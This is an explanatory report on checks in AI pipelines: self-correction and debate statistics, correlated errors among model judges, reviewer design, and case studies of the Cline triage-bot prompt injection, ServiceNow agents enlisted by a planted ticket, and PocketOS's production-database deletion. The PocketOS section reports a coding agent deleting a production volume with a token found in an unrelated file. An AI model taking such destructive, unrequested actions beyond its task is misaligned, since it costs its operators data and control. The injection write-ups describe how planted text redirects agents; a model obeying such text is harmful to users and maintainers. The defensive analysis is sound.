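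In Nilayam and colleagues' debates, between 1.3% and 21% of responses changed the previous answer, depending on the model and benchmark. Across debate and self-correction, 53% to 94% of the new answers were wrong. One likely reason is that the errors left for review are on the hardest questions. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that a model with 94% accuracy corrected 16.7% of its own errors, while two less accurate models corrected 27% and 29% of theirs.

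### Why accuracy can rise when most changes are wrong

Replacing one wrong answer with another wastes effort but leaves accuracy the same. Only two kinds of change affect it:

change in accuracy = share of answers corrected − share of answers spoiled

When gpt-4.1 debated the AIME problems, accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2%, even though the new answer was wrong in 84% of changes. Similarly, if a reviewer changes 20 wrong refund drafts and gets 4 of them right, 80% of its changes are wrong, but the shop has 4 more correct refunds.

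The cases where accuracy fell are harder to reconcile with Nilayam and colleagues' claim that fewer than 2% of changes started from a correct answer, because changes can lower accuracy only by turning right answers into wrong ones. When gpt-4.1 corrected itself on GPQA, it changed 21.65% of its answers, and 34% of those changes were right, so it corrected about 7.4% of all answers. Accuracy still fell by 2.0 points, so it must have turned about 9.4% of all answers from right to wrong, which is 43% of its changes. Answers that the marking program couldn't read might explain the fall, but then the model would have turned as many answers from right to wrong as it corrected, and a third of its changes would still have started from correct answers.

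The same calculation gives estimates for two of the debate groups.

| Group | Accuracy before and after | Changes to a wrong answer | Changes from a right answer (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 on AIME, debate | 36.7% → 45.2% | 84% | 5% |
| gpt-4.1 on GPQA, self-correction | 66.5% → 64.5% | 66% | 43% |
| Llama-1B on GSM8K, debate | 42% → 33% | 94% | 25% |

The share of answer changes that end in a wrong answer is a poor guide to whether review helped. For gpt-4.1, that share was lower on GPQA, where accuracy fell, than on AIME, where accuracy rose. Nilayam and colleagues predict that adding agents or rounds can't improve accuracy while most changes end in a wrong answer, but their AIME result contradicts this. A developer choosing a reviewer needs to measure how many right answers it makes wrong for each wrong answer it corrects.

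### Newer models and answers that are easy to check

Nilayam and colleagues ran their models without extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested self-correction on newer models, including some that reason this way, and found that it fixed some wrong answers and spoiled some correct ones. In one of their tasks, SAT, the model looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, which are hard to find but easy to check. The other two tasks in the table are multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

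| Task | Model | Answers corrected | Answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.0% |
| SAT | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| BBEH | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.8% | 13.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | DeepSeek V3.1 | 15.0% | 8.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.6% | 9.3% |

All five models in the study improved on SAT, and none changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. Averaged over the models, self-correction helped on every benchmark. But on questions with no easy check, even a strong model could introduce almost as many errors as it corrected. In the refund pipeline, a checker can easily verify the amount, but not whether the kettle arrived broken.

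A separate review may add less when a model already checks its work while reasoning. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, searched models' answers for phrases such as "let me check". Such phrases appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 and 73% from DeepSeek-R1, but in only 1% to 2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

Debate can also leave recent models' answers mostly unchanged. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), committees that included versions of GPT-5.6 discussed political and social questions. Their final choice matched their first in 92% to 97% of comparisons. The questions had no right answers, so the experiment can't show whether the models should have changed their answers.

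### Debate compared with a vote

The arguments may contribute little to debate's gains. In the AIME debates, 6.7 points of the 8.5-point gain came from the first exchange. Hao and colleagues compared debate with private reconsideration on 4,900 questions, taking the majority answer of the five copies for both methods. Both were right on 77.35% of questions, but the debates used 57% more tokens. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) found that a vote over nine independent answers matched a debate of the same size on three tasks and did better on a fourth.

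Agents in a debate also tend to follow the majority. Hao and colleagues tested this by choosing which answers from four peers an agent saw. When none of the peers was right, the agent's accuracy was 5.6%. It rose to 14.0% with one correct peer, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three.

Debate can lead a group to abandon a right answer. In *SLMJury* (2026), three copies of a small model debated whether answers to problems were correct. When they disagreed at first, wrong arguments from the others swayed the correct copy in 35% to 40% of cases. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested teams of ten small models and found that debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as self-correction, with equal or lower accuracy.

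*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found that mixture-of-agents, in which later models combine the answers of earlier ones, outperformed debate, voting and self-correction when all four methods were given the same amount of compute.

### How often models make the same mistake

A vote or a second reviewer helps only if the models fail on different cases. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a second set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Models used as judges also overestimated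 how often less accurate models were right, because a judge marks a wrong answer correct if it would have given the same answer itself.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much information a panel loses through shared errors. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between their errors, φ, was 0.39, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 identical. For k judges, a standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent votes:

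effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Nine judges were therefore equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. The answers counted as correct were those chosen by a majority of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings. But the panel was equivalent to only 2.0 independent judges on a different task, which had fixed answers.

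Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula needed to rework the earlier example of two refund checks. If the checks miss shares p₁ and p₂ of bad refunds, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then:

share both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

When each check misses 10%, this comes to 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

| Correlation | Where the figure comes from | Bad refunds paid, out of 1,000 |
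|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent checks | 10 |
| 0.26 | Models from different families | 33 |
| 0.36 | Models from the same family | 42 |
| 0.39 | The nine-judge panel | 45 |
| 1 | Identical misses | 100 |

The two middle figures for families come from Gorbett and colleagues. With a correlation of 0.39, the second check catches only 55 of the 100 bad refunds that the first lets through, compared with 90 if the checks were independent. It could catch even fewer, because Gorbett and colleagues had two models judge the same fixed claims, and they note that errors may correlate more when one model judges what another has written.

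Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and found that all of them failed the same 5.2% of mathematics problems, so a system that picks one of their answers, by a vote or any other method, could be right on at most 94.8% of the problems. Some of these failures may be marking errors, because Nilayam and colleagues found that more lenient marking raised scores on harder problems from the same benchmark by 2.7 to 6.7 points.

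### What makes a reviewer more independent

Developers often choose a reviewer from a different model family. In the table above, this reduces bad refunds paid from 42 to 33, provided the new reviewer is as accurate as the old one. If it misses 14% of bad refunds instead of 10%, the shop pays 41, almost as many as before. Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used simple classifiers to read models' judgements from their internal activity. In same-family pairs, both models accepted the same false claim in 9.8% of cases, compared with 8.9% in different-family pairs. With a second type of classifier, the different-family pairs did slightly worse.

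Lu and colleagues found a clearer benefit. They had models accept or reject answers to problems in nine benchmarks, and reviewers from other families improved results more than the model that wrote the answer or reviewers from its family. The results may differ from those of Gorbett and colleagues because the models were judging different things. Lu and colleagues found that models favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning, a bias that matters less when models judge fixed claims, as they did in Gorbett and colleagues' study, instead of solutions.

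Giving the reviewer different evidence can remove errors that changing the model cannot, such as those caused by the forged photograph in the earlier example. Cai and colleagues point out that taking more samples reduces random variation but leaves a shared systematic error unchanged. A reviewer that also has the courier's delivery record can detect that the parcel never left the warehouse.

Tools provide another kind of independence. A program that looks up an order or recalculates a total isn't prone to the same errors as a language model, as the number-matching gates in the financial pipeline showed. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) describes a system by Akinfaderin and Diallo that calls a symbolic solver, which tests statements by fixed logical rules, when five models split three to two. Limiting the solver to split votes saves computation, but it never runs when all five models make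 the same mistake. A lookup in the shop's sales records, by contrast, can run on every refund.

### Rejecting instead of rewriting

A reviewer that can only approve or reject may still approve a bad refund or hold up a good one, but it can't replace the drafted amount with a wrong one. Corrections then come from a more reliable source. If the reviewer rejects the £900 draft, ordinary code can copy £90 from the sales record. If it rejects a draft because the kettle may not have been broken, an employee can ask for a photograph.

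*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) compares a model's review of its own solutions with reviews by other models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. A reviewer accepted or rejected each solution, with a written criticism, and Flash-Lite revised the rejected ones once. Tanveer ran the review separately with three models: Flash-Lite itself, gpt-oss-20b from another family, and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

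The table also shows what would have happened if a person had handled the rejected answers instead of Flash-Lite.

| Reviewer | Answers rejected | Of these, already right | Wrong answers left after Flash-Lite revises | Wrong answers that reach no person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 48 | 48 |
| Flash-Lite itself | 59 | 18 | 42 | 7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28 | 1 | 36 | 21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 0 | 48 | 46 |

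With gpt-oss-20b as reviewer, 27 wrong answers were rejected. Revision corrected 12 of them and made no correct answers wrong, but a pipeline that accepted every revision would have passed on the other 15, which were still wrong. Sending the rejected answers to a person would have stopped all 27.

The choice of reviewer also depends on what follows a rejection. When Flash-Lite revised the answers, gpt-oss-20b was the better reviewer, although the difference could be due to chance. Flash-Lite did little harm as its own reviewer mainly because it kept 15 of the 18 right answers it had rejected. The 3 it changed all became wrong. If a person handled the rejections, Flash-Lite would let through a third as many wrong answers as gpt-oss-20b, but the person would have to examine 59 answers instead of 28. That may be worthwhile for large payments, while for small refunds the shop might prefer fewer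 interruptions.

This was a small pilot, and the reviewers differed in both family and ability, so it can't separate the effects of the two. Tanveer also counted unreadable reviews as approvals, including 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews. A payment pipeline should treat an unreadable review as a rejection.

*Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) tested a system that reuses stored answers to similar questions. When a verifier rejects a stored answer, the system normally asks a model for a new one. The study also tried having a model edit the rejected answer to fit the new question, and reported a negative result. The comparison favoured asking for a new answer, however, because the simulation assumed that every new answer was correct.

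Asking the first model for a new draft after each rejection can also work. Lu and colleagues show that as the number of attempts grows without limit, the expected accuracy approaches the share of accepted answers that are right. The improvement therefore approaches that share minus the model's original accuracy, and their tests with up to ten attempts closely matched this prediction.

Repeated attempts are risky when the model can't produce a correct answer, for instance because the order record is missing. Suppose every draft is bad and the reviewer misses 10% of bad drafts, independently each time. The chance that it approves one within ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A limit of two attempts reduces this to 19%. If the reviewer rejects both drafts, the refund should go to an employee.

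## Cline's issue triage bot: unchecked handoffs from a bug report to a software release

A reviewing model can only catch problems in text that reaches it. In some pipelines, a model acts once, near the start, and ordinary programs do the rest. Cline, an open-source AI coding assistant, had a pipeline like this in the winter of 2025–26. A model read bug reports from the public, and an instruction planted in one of them could lead, through two automated jobs, to an unauthorised release of Cline.

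Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) gives the company's account. Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, describes how he found the flaw and tried to report it.

### From the bot to the unauthorised release

Cline's developers keep their code on GitHub, where anyone with an account can file a bug report, called an issue. On 21 December 2025 they added an automated job that ran Anthropic's Claude on each new issue to investigate it and post a first reply. Claude could use a shell, the program that runs typed commands. The job copied the issue's title straight into Claude's prompt, so a stranger could put a prompt injection in the title.

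The triage job ran on a temporary machine. It could read the code but not change it, and it could reply to issues. The only secret it could access directly was the key Cline used to call Claude. But it shared a cache (files that jobs save to speed up later runs) with the job that published a test version of Cline every night. The nightly job held credentials for npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages, and for two marketplaces that distribute editor extensions. An attacker who controlled the triage machine could replace files in the cache and, once the nightly job loaded them, run code with access to those credentials.

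Khan reported this on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private channel and by email. He tried to reach the company three more times, got no real answer, and published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the bot within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but the team deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active.

The next day, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working Cline credentials. He told Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had revoked all the old tokens. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the live npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. It differed from the previous version only in its version number and one added line, which installed another program, OpenClaw, on the user's computer. The bad version was available for about eight hours before Cline replaced it.

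The harm was small. Likhith's *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (2026) counts about 4,000 downloads and describes OpenClaw as dangerous to install secretly, because it is an AI agent with wide access to the computer and normally keeps running in the background. Plate's *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (2026) reports that this installation did not start the background service and says the attack looked more like a prank. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), a copy of the official advisory, rates the severity as low. But the added line could have installed anything. Cline's editor extension, which has more than five million installs, was unaffected because the team had replaced the marketplace tokens correctly.

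### What nobody has confirmed about the theft

SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* (2026) says that no one has publicly confirmed how the attacker got the token. Cline's post-mortem explains what an attacker could have done through the bot, but gives no evidence that this attacker did it. The Hacker News (2026) presents Khan's route as what happened, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026) uses the word "reportedly".

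The evidence for the cache route is circumstantial but fairly strong. Several nightly runs failed between 31 January and 3 February in an unusual way that matches the traces of a tool Khan had published to demonstrate cache attacks. Khan says he tested the prompt injection only on a copy of Cline's repository, where Claude followed the planted instruction every time. He calls the triage bot the most obvious way into the cache but does not claim to know that the attacker used it. It is also unclear whether one person caused the failed runs, sent the email and published version 2.3.0.

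### Six handoffs and what each stage relied on

If the attacker got in through the bot, the attack passed through six handoffs. At each one, the receiving stage relied on a fact that was true but had little to do with whether its input was safe.

| Handoff | What the receiving stage relied on | A check that would have broken the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report to model | The sender had a GitHub account | Run the model only when a maintainer asks for it |
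| Model to shell | The command came from the model | Permit only commands that read files or answer issues |
| Shell to cache | The job ran on the project's main branch | Refuse writes from jobs that outsiders can start |
| Cache to release job | The saved files had the expected name | Build without the cache, or verify the files themselves |
| Credential to registry | The token was valid | Accept releases only from the project's own release job |
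| Registry to user | This was the newest version of Cline | Refuse a version that has no signed record of its build |

The command that Claude ran in Khan's tests installed a package, which developers do many times a day. The harmful code was inside the package and ran automatically during installation, before Claude could read it. A reviewing model that saw only the command might have approved it too. An allowlist that left out installation commands would have blocked it.

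The nightly job did check the name of a cache entry before reusing the packages saved in it. Its developers had noted in its configuration that it should reuse packages only if the project's list of dependencies matched exactly, and the job looked for an entry whose name it computed from that list. The name indicated which files should be in the entry, but an attacker could store different files under the same name, and the job never checked the contents.

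No model took part after the second handoff. The shell, the cache, the nightly job and the registry are all ordinary programs, so a filter on the text going into or out of Claude would have covered only the start of the attack. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) makes a similar point, that a scanner for prompt injection won't catch a poisoned cache. (Snyk, a security company, is a partner of Cline.)

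An attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, shows that the later handoffs were dangerous even without a model. According to SLSA (2026), a project that sets security standards for software builds, attackers got in on 11 May 2026 by proposing a code change, which one of TanStack's jobs ran with the project's own permissions. They then poisoned the shared cache and reached the release job, much as Khan had described for Cline.

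### A cache as a handoff between jobs with different permissions

Cline had sensibly restricted the triage job's permissions. The job had no access to the important publishing secrets, which limited what a prompt injection could do directly (Willison, 2026). But the permissions of the different stages combined to let a stranger publish Cline, which nobody had decided to allow. A stranger could only file a report, but the report could lead the model to run commands, the commands could write to the cache, and the cache could supply code to the nightly job, which could publish releases. The nightly job was a confused deputy, meaning that it used its own authority on behalf of whoever had written the cached files.

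The cache was also easy to overlook as a handoff, because neither job sent anything to the other. GitHub let every job on the main branch read and write the cache, including jobs whose configuration never mentioned caching. A developer reading the two configuration files would not have found the connection. The triage job could have finished hours before the nightly job loaded the files, so nobody watching a single run would have seen the whole attack.

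The kettle shop would have the same weakness if the machine that ran its email-reading model could write to the folder the payment program loaded its settings from. A strict schema for refund requests wouldn't help, because the attack wouldn't go through a refund request.

GitHub closed this route for most projects in June 2026. According to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), a job on the main branch can no longer write to the shared cache if someone other than a collaborator can start it. This rule covers Cline's triage job. The cache service is a good place for the check because the check depends only on how the job started, and the cache service has that information. Unlike the default in MCP's libraries for starting local servers, the check also protects developers who never realised that their jobs shared a cache. A few harmless jobs can no longer save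 files to the cache and run more slowly. Jobs that start when a collaborator adds code can still write to it, so the change doesn't help if malicious code is already in the project. GitHub has since also let developers limit cache access for individual jobs.

### Cline's repairs

Removing the bot closed the suspected entry point, but somebody probably had the token by 9 February. Cline says any future automation of this kind will be read-only and have no shell access. Khan had suggested keeping the bot with a much shorter list of tools, which would have preserved the automatic replies, but a planted instruction could still have made the bot post something false or offensive.

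Cline also stopped using the cache in any job that handles publishing credentials. This protects against more attacks than removing the bot does, because it works however an attacker reaches the cache. Builds take a few minutes longer as a result. GitHub gives the same advice in the documentation for its code scanner, and recommends that anyone who must use a cache in a release job validate its contents first.

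The replacement of the npm token failed because the team relied on npm's page of tokens for the organisation to confirm it. The page showed no active tokens, but it did not list the exposed one. Saltzer and colleagues' argument applies here too, because the page was an intermediate report and the result that mattered was whether npm would refuse the old token. Cline now requires staff to test that a revoked credential no longer works, or to match its fingerprint, before they count it as replaced.

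An existing safeguard had failed in a similar way. Cline told Khan on 10 February that production releases needed a maintainer's approval, which Cline thought had reduced the exposure. But the approval was a step in Cline's own release job, and npm did not require it. npm ties a token to a package, and Cline published its nightly and production versions as one package, so the nightly job's token could publish either. Whoever published version 2.3.0 bypassed the release job. Khan recommended a separate package for nightly versions, with credentials that worked only for that package. Cline's list of repairs doesn't include this. Cline instead got rid of long-lived npm tokens, the kind of credential that was stolen.

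The company also promised a formal process with deadlines for handling vulnerability reports. Khan's first report had gone unanswered for 39 days, and the suspicious nightly runs began about a month into that period. A quick reply might have prevented the theft even without the technical changes.

### What a signed build record can show

Cline now publishes to npm only through trusted publishing. When the release job runs, GitHub issues it a short-lived proof of identity, which npm checks instead of a stored token before accepting the package. The process also produces a signed record, called a provenance attestation, that links the package to the source commit and the job run that built it. The signature goes into a public log, and anyone can verify it.

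A thief who publishes with a stolen token from outside the project's build system can't produce this kind of attestation, so its absence exposes the theft. Version 2.3.0 had no attestation, and an ordinary account published it instead of GitHub's build service. Likhith's company, StepSecurity, flagged both differences 14 minutes after the release.

Plate compared the bad version, which had no attestation, with a nightly version that had one. He concluded that Cline had already set up trusted publishing but had not turned off token publishing, which npm strongly recommends restricting. Likhith goes further, saying that all of Cline's earlier releases had used trusted publishing. That is hard to reconcile with Khan's finding that the nightly job held an npm token, but the two agree that the missing attestation was a warning sign.

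npm accepted the release anyway, and users' computers installed it. The evidence was public, and no stage had to act on it. Plate advises users to look for attestations that suddenly disappear, but admits that they can do this by hand only for packages they install directly. A typical project also pulls in hundreds or thousands of packages indirectly, so the installer would have to do the checking. It couldn't simply reject every package without a record, because many have none. A rule against versions that lack a record their predecessors had would be more practical.

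These records are much less useful against a poisoned cache. npm's *Generating provenance statements* cautions that an attestation does not guarantee that a package is free of malicious code. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that attackers published 84 malicious versions of TanStack packages in six minutes. Their code ran inside the genuine release job, so it could take the job's proof of identity from the machine's memory and publish with it. Every package had a valid attestation naming the right repository, job and branch.

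As SLSA explains, the attestations were accurate because they recorded where the build had run. They couldn't show that someone had tampered with the files it used. If Cline had allowed only trusted publishing in January, an attacker in its nightly job could have tried the same attack. Cline's decision to keep caches out of its release jobs therefore matters at least as much as its new build records.

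SLSA sorts build systems into levels. npm's attestations meet Level 2, which requires a hosted build service and an authenticated record. Level 3 also requires the build service to prevent one build from altering another's cache and to prevent the build's own code from reaching the signing credentials. According to SLSA, a system meeting Level 3 would have prevented the poisoning of TanStack's cache.

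Other evidence could have exposed the TanStack packages sooner. Both release runs failed because a test caught a problem, but the attacker had already used the stolen identity to publish the packages. An alert for any package published during a failed run would have revealed the attack within minutes. Another check is to rebuild a package from the same source on a separate machine and compare the results, though this works only for software that builds identically each time.

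### New checks at the registry and the installer

GitHub, which also runs npm, added checks at the last two handoffs in 2026 (GitHub, 2026). With staged publishing, a new version waits until a maintainer approves it using two-factor authentication. This would very likely have stopped version 2.3.0 if it had existed and Cline had turned it on, because nobody at Cline was expecting a release. It offers less protection when the attacker's code is inside a release the maintainers expect. Since September, maintainers can approve a staged version only after a malware scan has finished, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). The same update lets a package have separate trusted publishing set-ups for stable and test versions. Some maintainers had kept a long-lived token because one set-up couldn't cover both.

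Version 12 of npm's installer turns off installation scripts by default. That would have blocked the line that installed OpenClaw, but an attacker could instead have put malicious code in Cline's main program, and it would have run the next time the user opened Cline.

Dependabot, GitHub's tool for keeping a project's packages up to date, now waits three days before it suggests a new version, except for security fixes. Version 2.3.0 was available for eight hours, so with this delay, a project that relied on Dependabot for updates would never have received it. The delay helps only if somebody else examines the new version in the meantime, as StepSecurity did.

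### ServiceNow agents that enlist other agents

Permissions can also add up between models. ServiceNow sells software for managing companies' internal requests, and its Now Assist product includes AI agents that can find one another and share work. AppOmni, a security company, found that an outsider's text could exploit this ability (The Hacker News, November 2025).

Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of research, gave an administrator access to two of ServiceNow's standard agents. One categorised support tickets, and the other could read, create and change records. A user with few permissions then filed a ticket containing an instruction to copy the text of a second ticket, which the user was not allowed to read, and a note that the agent could look for other agents to help. When the administrator triggered the first agent, it enlisted the second, which copied the confidential text into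 the user's own ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user administrator rights.

The attack worked because agents normally run with the permissions of the person who starts the conversation, regardless of who wrote the text they read. Reducing a model's privileges to those of the text's author, the rule David C passed on, would have blocked it. Unlike in Cline's pipeline, models were on both sides of the critical handoff, and administrators could change the setting that connected them. By default, though, agents deployed to the same chat channel joined one team and could discover each other, often without the administrator realising.

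AppOmni recommends putting agents with different duties in separate teams and requiring a person to approve each use of a powerful tool. Separate teams limit a hijacked agent to what its own team can do. AppOmni sells a product that monitors for such attacks, but customers can apply both remedies using only ServiceNow's own settings. The demonstration took place in a test set-up, and AppOmni reported no victims. AppOmni says ServiceNow confirmed that the agents were behaving as intended and clarified its documentation, so changing the defaults was still up to each customer's administrator.

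## The PocketOS database deletion: the last service before an irreversible act

The attacks on Cline and on ServiceNow's agents began with text from an outsider, but no attacker was involved when PocketOS lost its production database in April 2026. PocketOS is a small company that makes booking management software for car rental businesses. An AI coding agent deleted the database with one valid request to Railway, the company that hosted it. Railway was the last service that could have stopped or reversed the deletion, but it had no way to tell whether anyone at PocketOS wanted the database deleted.

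### From a staging task to a missing database

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account of what the agent did in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. On Friday 24 April, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It hit a credential mismatch and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a service's data.

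To do that, it needed a token, a string of characters that shows a service what the caller may do. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send Railway's programming interface (API) a `volumeDelete` instruction with the identifier of the volume that held the production database. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

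Deleting the volume also deleted its backups, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday, customers arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental businesses had no record of these customers. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. Railway recovered it on Sunday. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. Crane's earlier post had already quoted a reply from Cooper, so the 30 minutes probably started with a later conversation. PocketOS was without its recent data for about two days.

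Railway's account agrees on the request and the recovery. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made the backups look unavailable to the customer, and that Railway also keeps offsite copies in case of a disaster. Neither he nor Cooper says which copy Railway restored. Customers could not count on Railway to recover deleted data. On 13 April, antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgress volume lost* deleting the wrong production volume with the same instruction, and a Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent.

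### What Railway could tell from the request

The request was well formed, the token was valid and `volumeDelete` was an operation that Railway offered. Abdelwahab writes that the API treated the request like one from any deployment script. npm had similarly accepted Cline's stolen token, but nobody had stolen PocketOS's token. A policy like CaMeL's, which checks where data came from, might also have allowed the request, because the token came from PocketOS's own files.

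Railway could look up which environment the volume belonged to and whether a running service was using it. That was enough to classify the deletion as risky, but not to establish whether anyone had intended it, since a company shutting down an old product might send exactly the same request. Asking for a reason wouldn't have established intent either, because the agent would have supplied the reason too.

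### What the agent's instructions could prevent

Both Cursor and PocketOS had given the agent written rules. When Crane asked it to explain the deletion, it quoted a rule against guessing and another against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, so the second rule, read literally, doesn't cover a request to a hosting company. The rule against guessing helps only if the model recognises that it is guessing. The agent said it had assumed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging.

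A rule that named `volumeDelete` would probably have made the deletion less likely. But it would still have been text in the model's prompt, and nothing would have blocked the request if the model didn't follow it. Crane likewise calls system prompts "advisory, not enforcing".

Crane also presents the agent's explanation as a confession. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that AI systems generate such text from patterns in their training data and the conversation, and that agents can be sycophantic. The explanation is therefore weak evidence of why the agent acted, but Crane says the rules it quoted are consistent with Cursor's documented wording and his own project's rules.

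### The case against each party

Anthropic's model deleted something nobody had asked it to delete, using a credential meant for another job. That would be a bad decision in any coding tool, but Anthropic had no information about PocketOS's volumes and could only make such decisions rarer. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that a newer model, Claude Opus 5, still mistook a production database for a test one in July, and that backups saved only part of the data. Anthropic doesn't rely on the model's judgement alone in its own coding tool. When a user turns on automatic mode, the tool drops any rule that allows all shell commands, so that a classifier can review the dangerous ones.

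Crane accuses Cursor of advertising guardrails against destructive actions and says those guardrails failed. Cursor's *Agent Security* page says that terminal commands need the user's approval by default, and warns users never to choose the "Run Everything" mode. Crane's post doesn't mention which setting PocketOS used. If approval was on and the command ran without it, Cursor's check failed. If someone at PocketOS had turned approval off, or approved the command without reading it, much of the blame Crane places on Cursor belongs to PocketOS.

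Cursor has since changed its defaults. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, commands now run where possible in a sandbox that can reach only listed domains, and the default list doesn't include Railway's. Under these defaults, the agent would have had to run its request outside the sandbox, after a small model that Cursor says can make mistakes had reviewed it. Since October, users have also been able to require approval before the agent reads files outside the project folder. This setting is off by default and wouldn't protect a token kept inside the folder.

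PocketOS kept a powerful token where its agent could read it, and had no recent backup outside Railway. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) describes an online reaction that largely blamed Crane. Information Age reports that he answered one such criticism with "Didn't give it access, it found it". This is a poor defence of leaving the token in a file. His better defence was that he thought the token could only manage domains, and Railway's page for creating tokens gave no warning that it could do more. Abdelwahab concedes that the page didn't make the right choice obvious.

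Railway's dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletions through its API took effect immediately. The company had also received warnings. Besides antjanlaban's accident, tlonny had asked in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)* how to stop backups from disappearing with a volume, and mariocodesforfun had asked about read-only tokens in *API Token Read Only Access*. In Railway's defence, its documentation described API deletion as permanent, and permanent API deletion is not unusual. Akamai's *Delete a volume* likewise says that deletion through its API cannot be undone. An O'Reilly commentary argues that customers of the largest cloud companies would have lost the data unless they had their own backups.

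Only PocketOS and Railway have given their accounts. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but Leib's report quotes neither. On the available evidence, PocketOS bears most of the responsibility for not keeping a recent copy elsewhere, a precaution that could have limited the loss whatever the agent did. Railway bears most of the responsibility for the deletion taking effect immediately. It had already built the remedy, and extending it to the API would have protected every customer, including those whose mistakes had nothing to do with AI.

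### Four protections and what they need to know

| Protection | What someone must know about the caller's intent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow credentials | Which operations the caller will need, decided in advance | Legitimate work fails when the forecast is wrong |
| Confirmation outside the agent's reach | Whether a person wants this particular deletion | Automated jobs wait for an answer |
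| Delayed deletion | Nothing | Unwanted data takes up space until the delay ends |
| Separate backups | Nothing | Extra storage, and the loss of changes since the last copy |

A token that could only manage domains would have prevented the deletion. Crane complains that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning that it could do anything, while Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed. Railway's *Public API* page explains much of the disagreement. Railway's ordinary tokens can be limited to an account, a workspace or one environment, but the page lists no way to limit them by operation. A token for staging alone would have protected the production database, but one created to manage production's domains might still have been able to delete production's volumes. DigitalOcean's *Scopes for API Tokens* describes separate permissions to read, create, update and delete.

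Narrow permissions also block legitimate deletions. brezzy1337 reported in *API token cannot perform serviceDelete mutation despite personal token with broad capability* that they could create services through the API but not delete them. A Railway employee explained that the token came from a login process in which users grant limited permissions, and that this one lacked permission to delete. The employee suggested a personal token, because that check doesn't apply to personal tokens. A developer in a hurry could easily end up this way with the kind of token PocketOS had.

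Confirmation obtains the missing information by asking a person. Crane proposes several forms, including typing the volume's name and approving the deletion by text message or email. Some are weaker than others, because an agent can type the name itself, and can approve by email if it has access to the mailbox. Railway's dashboard already let only administrators make destructive changes, and required two-factor authentication if the customer had set it up. Applying the same checks to every API call would break scripts that delete test databases overnight. Railway could require confirmation only for production volumes, but this would depend on customers labelling their environments correctly.

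### How delayed deletion replaces a check

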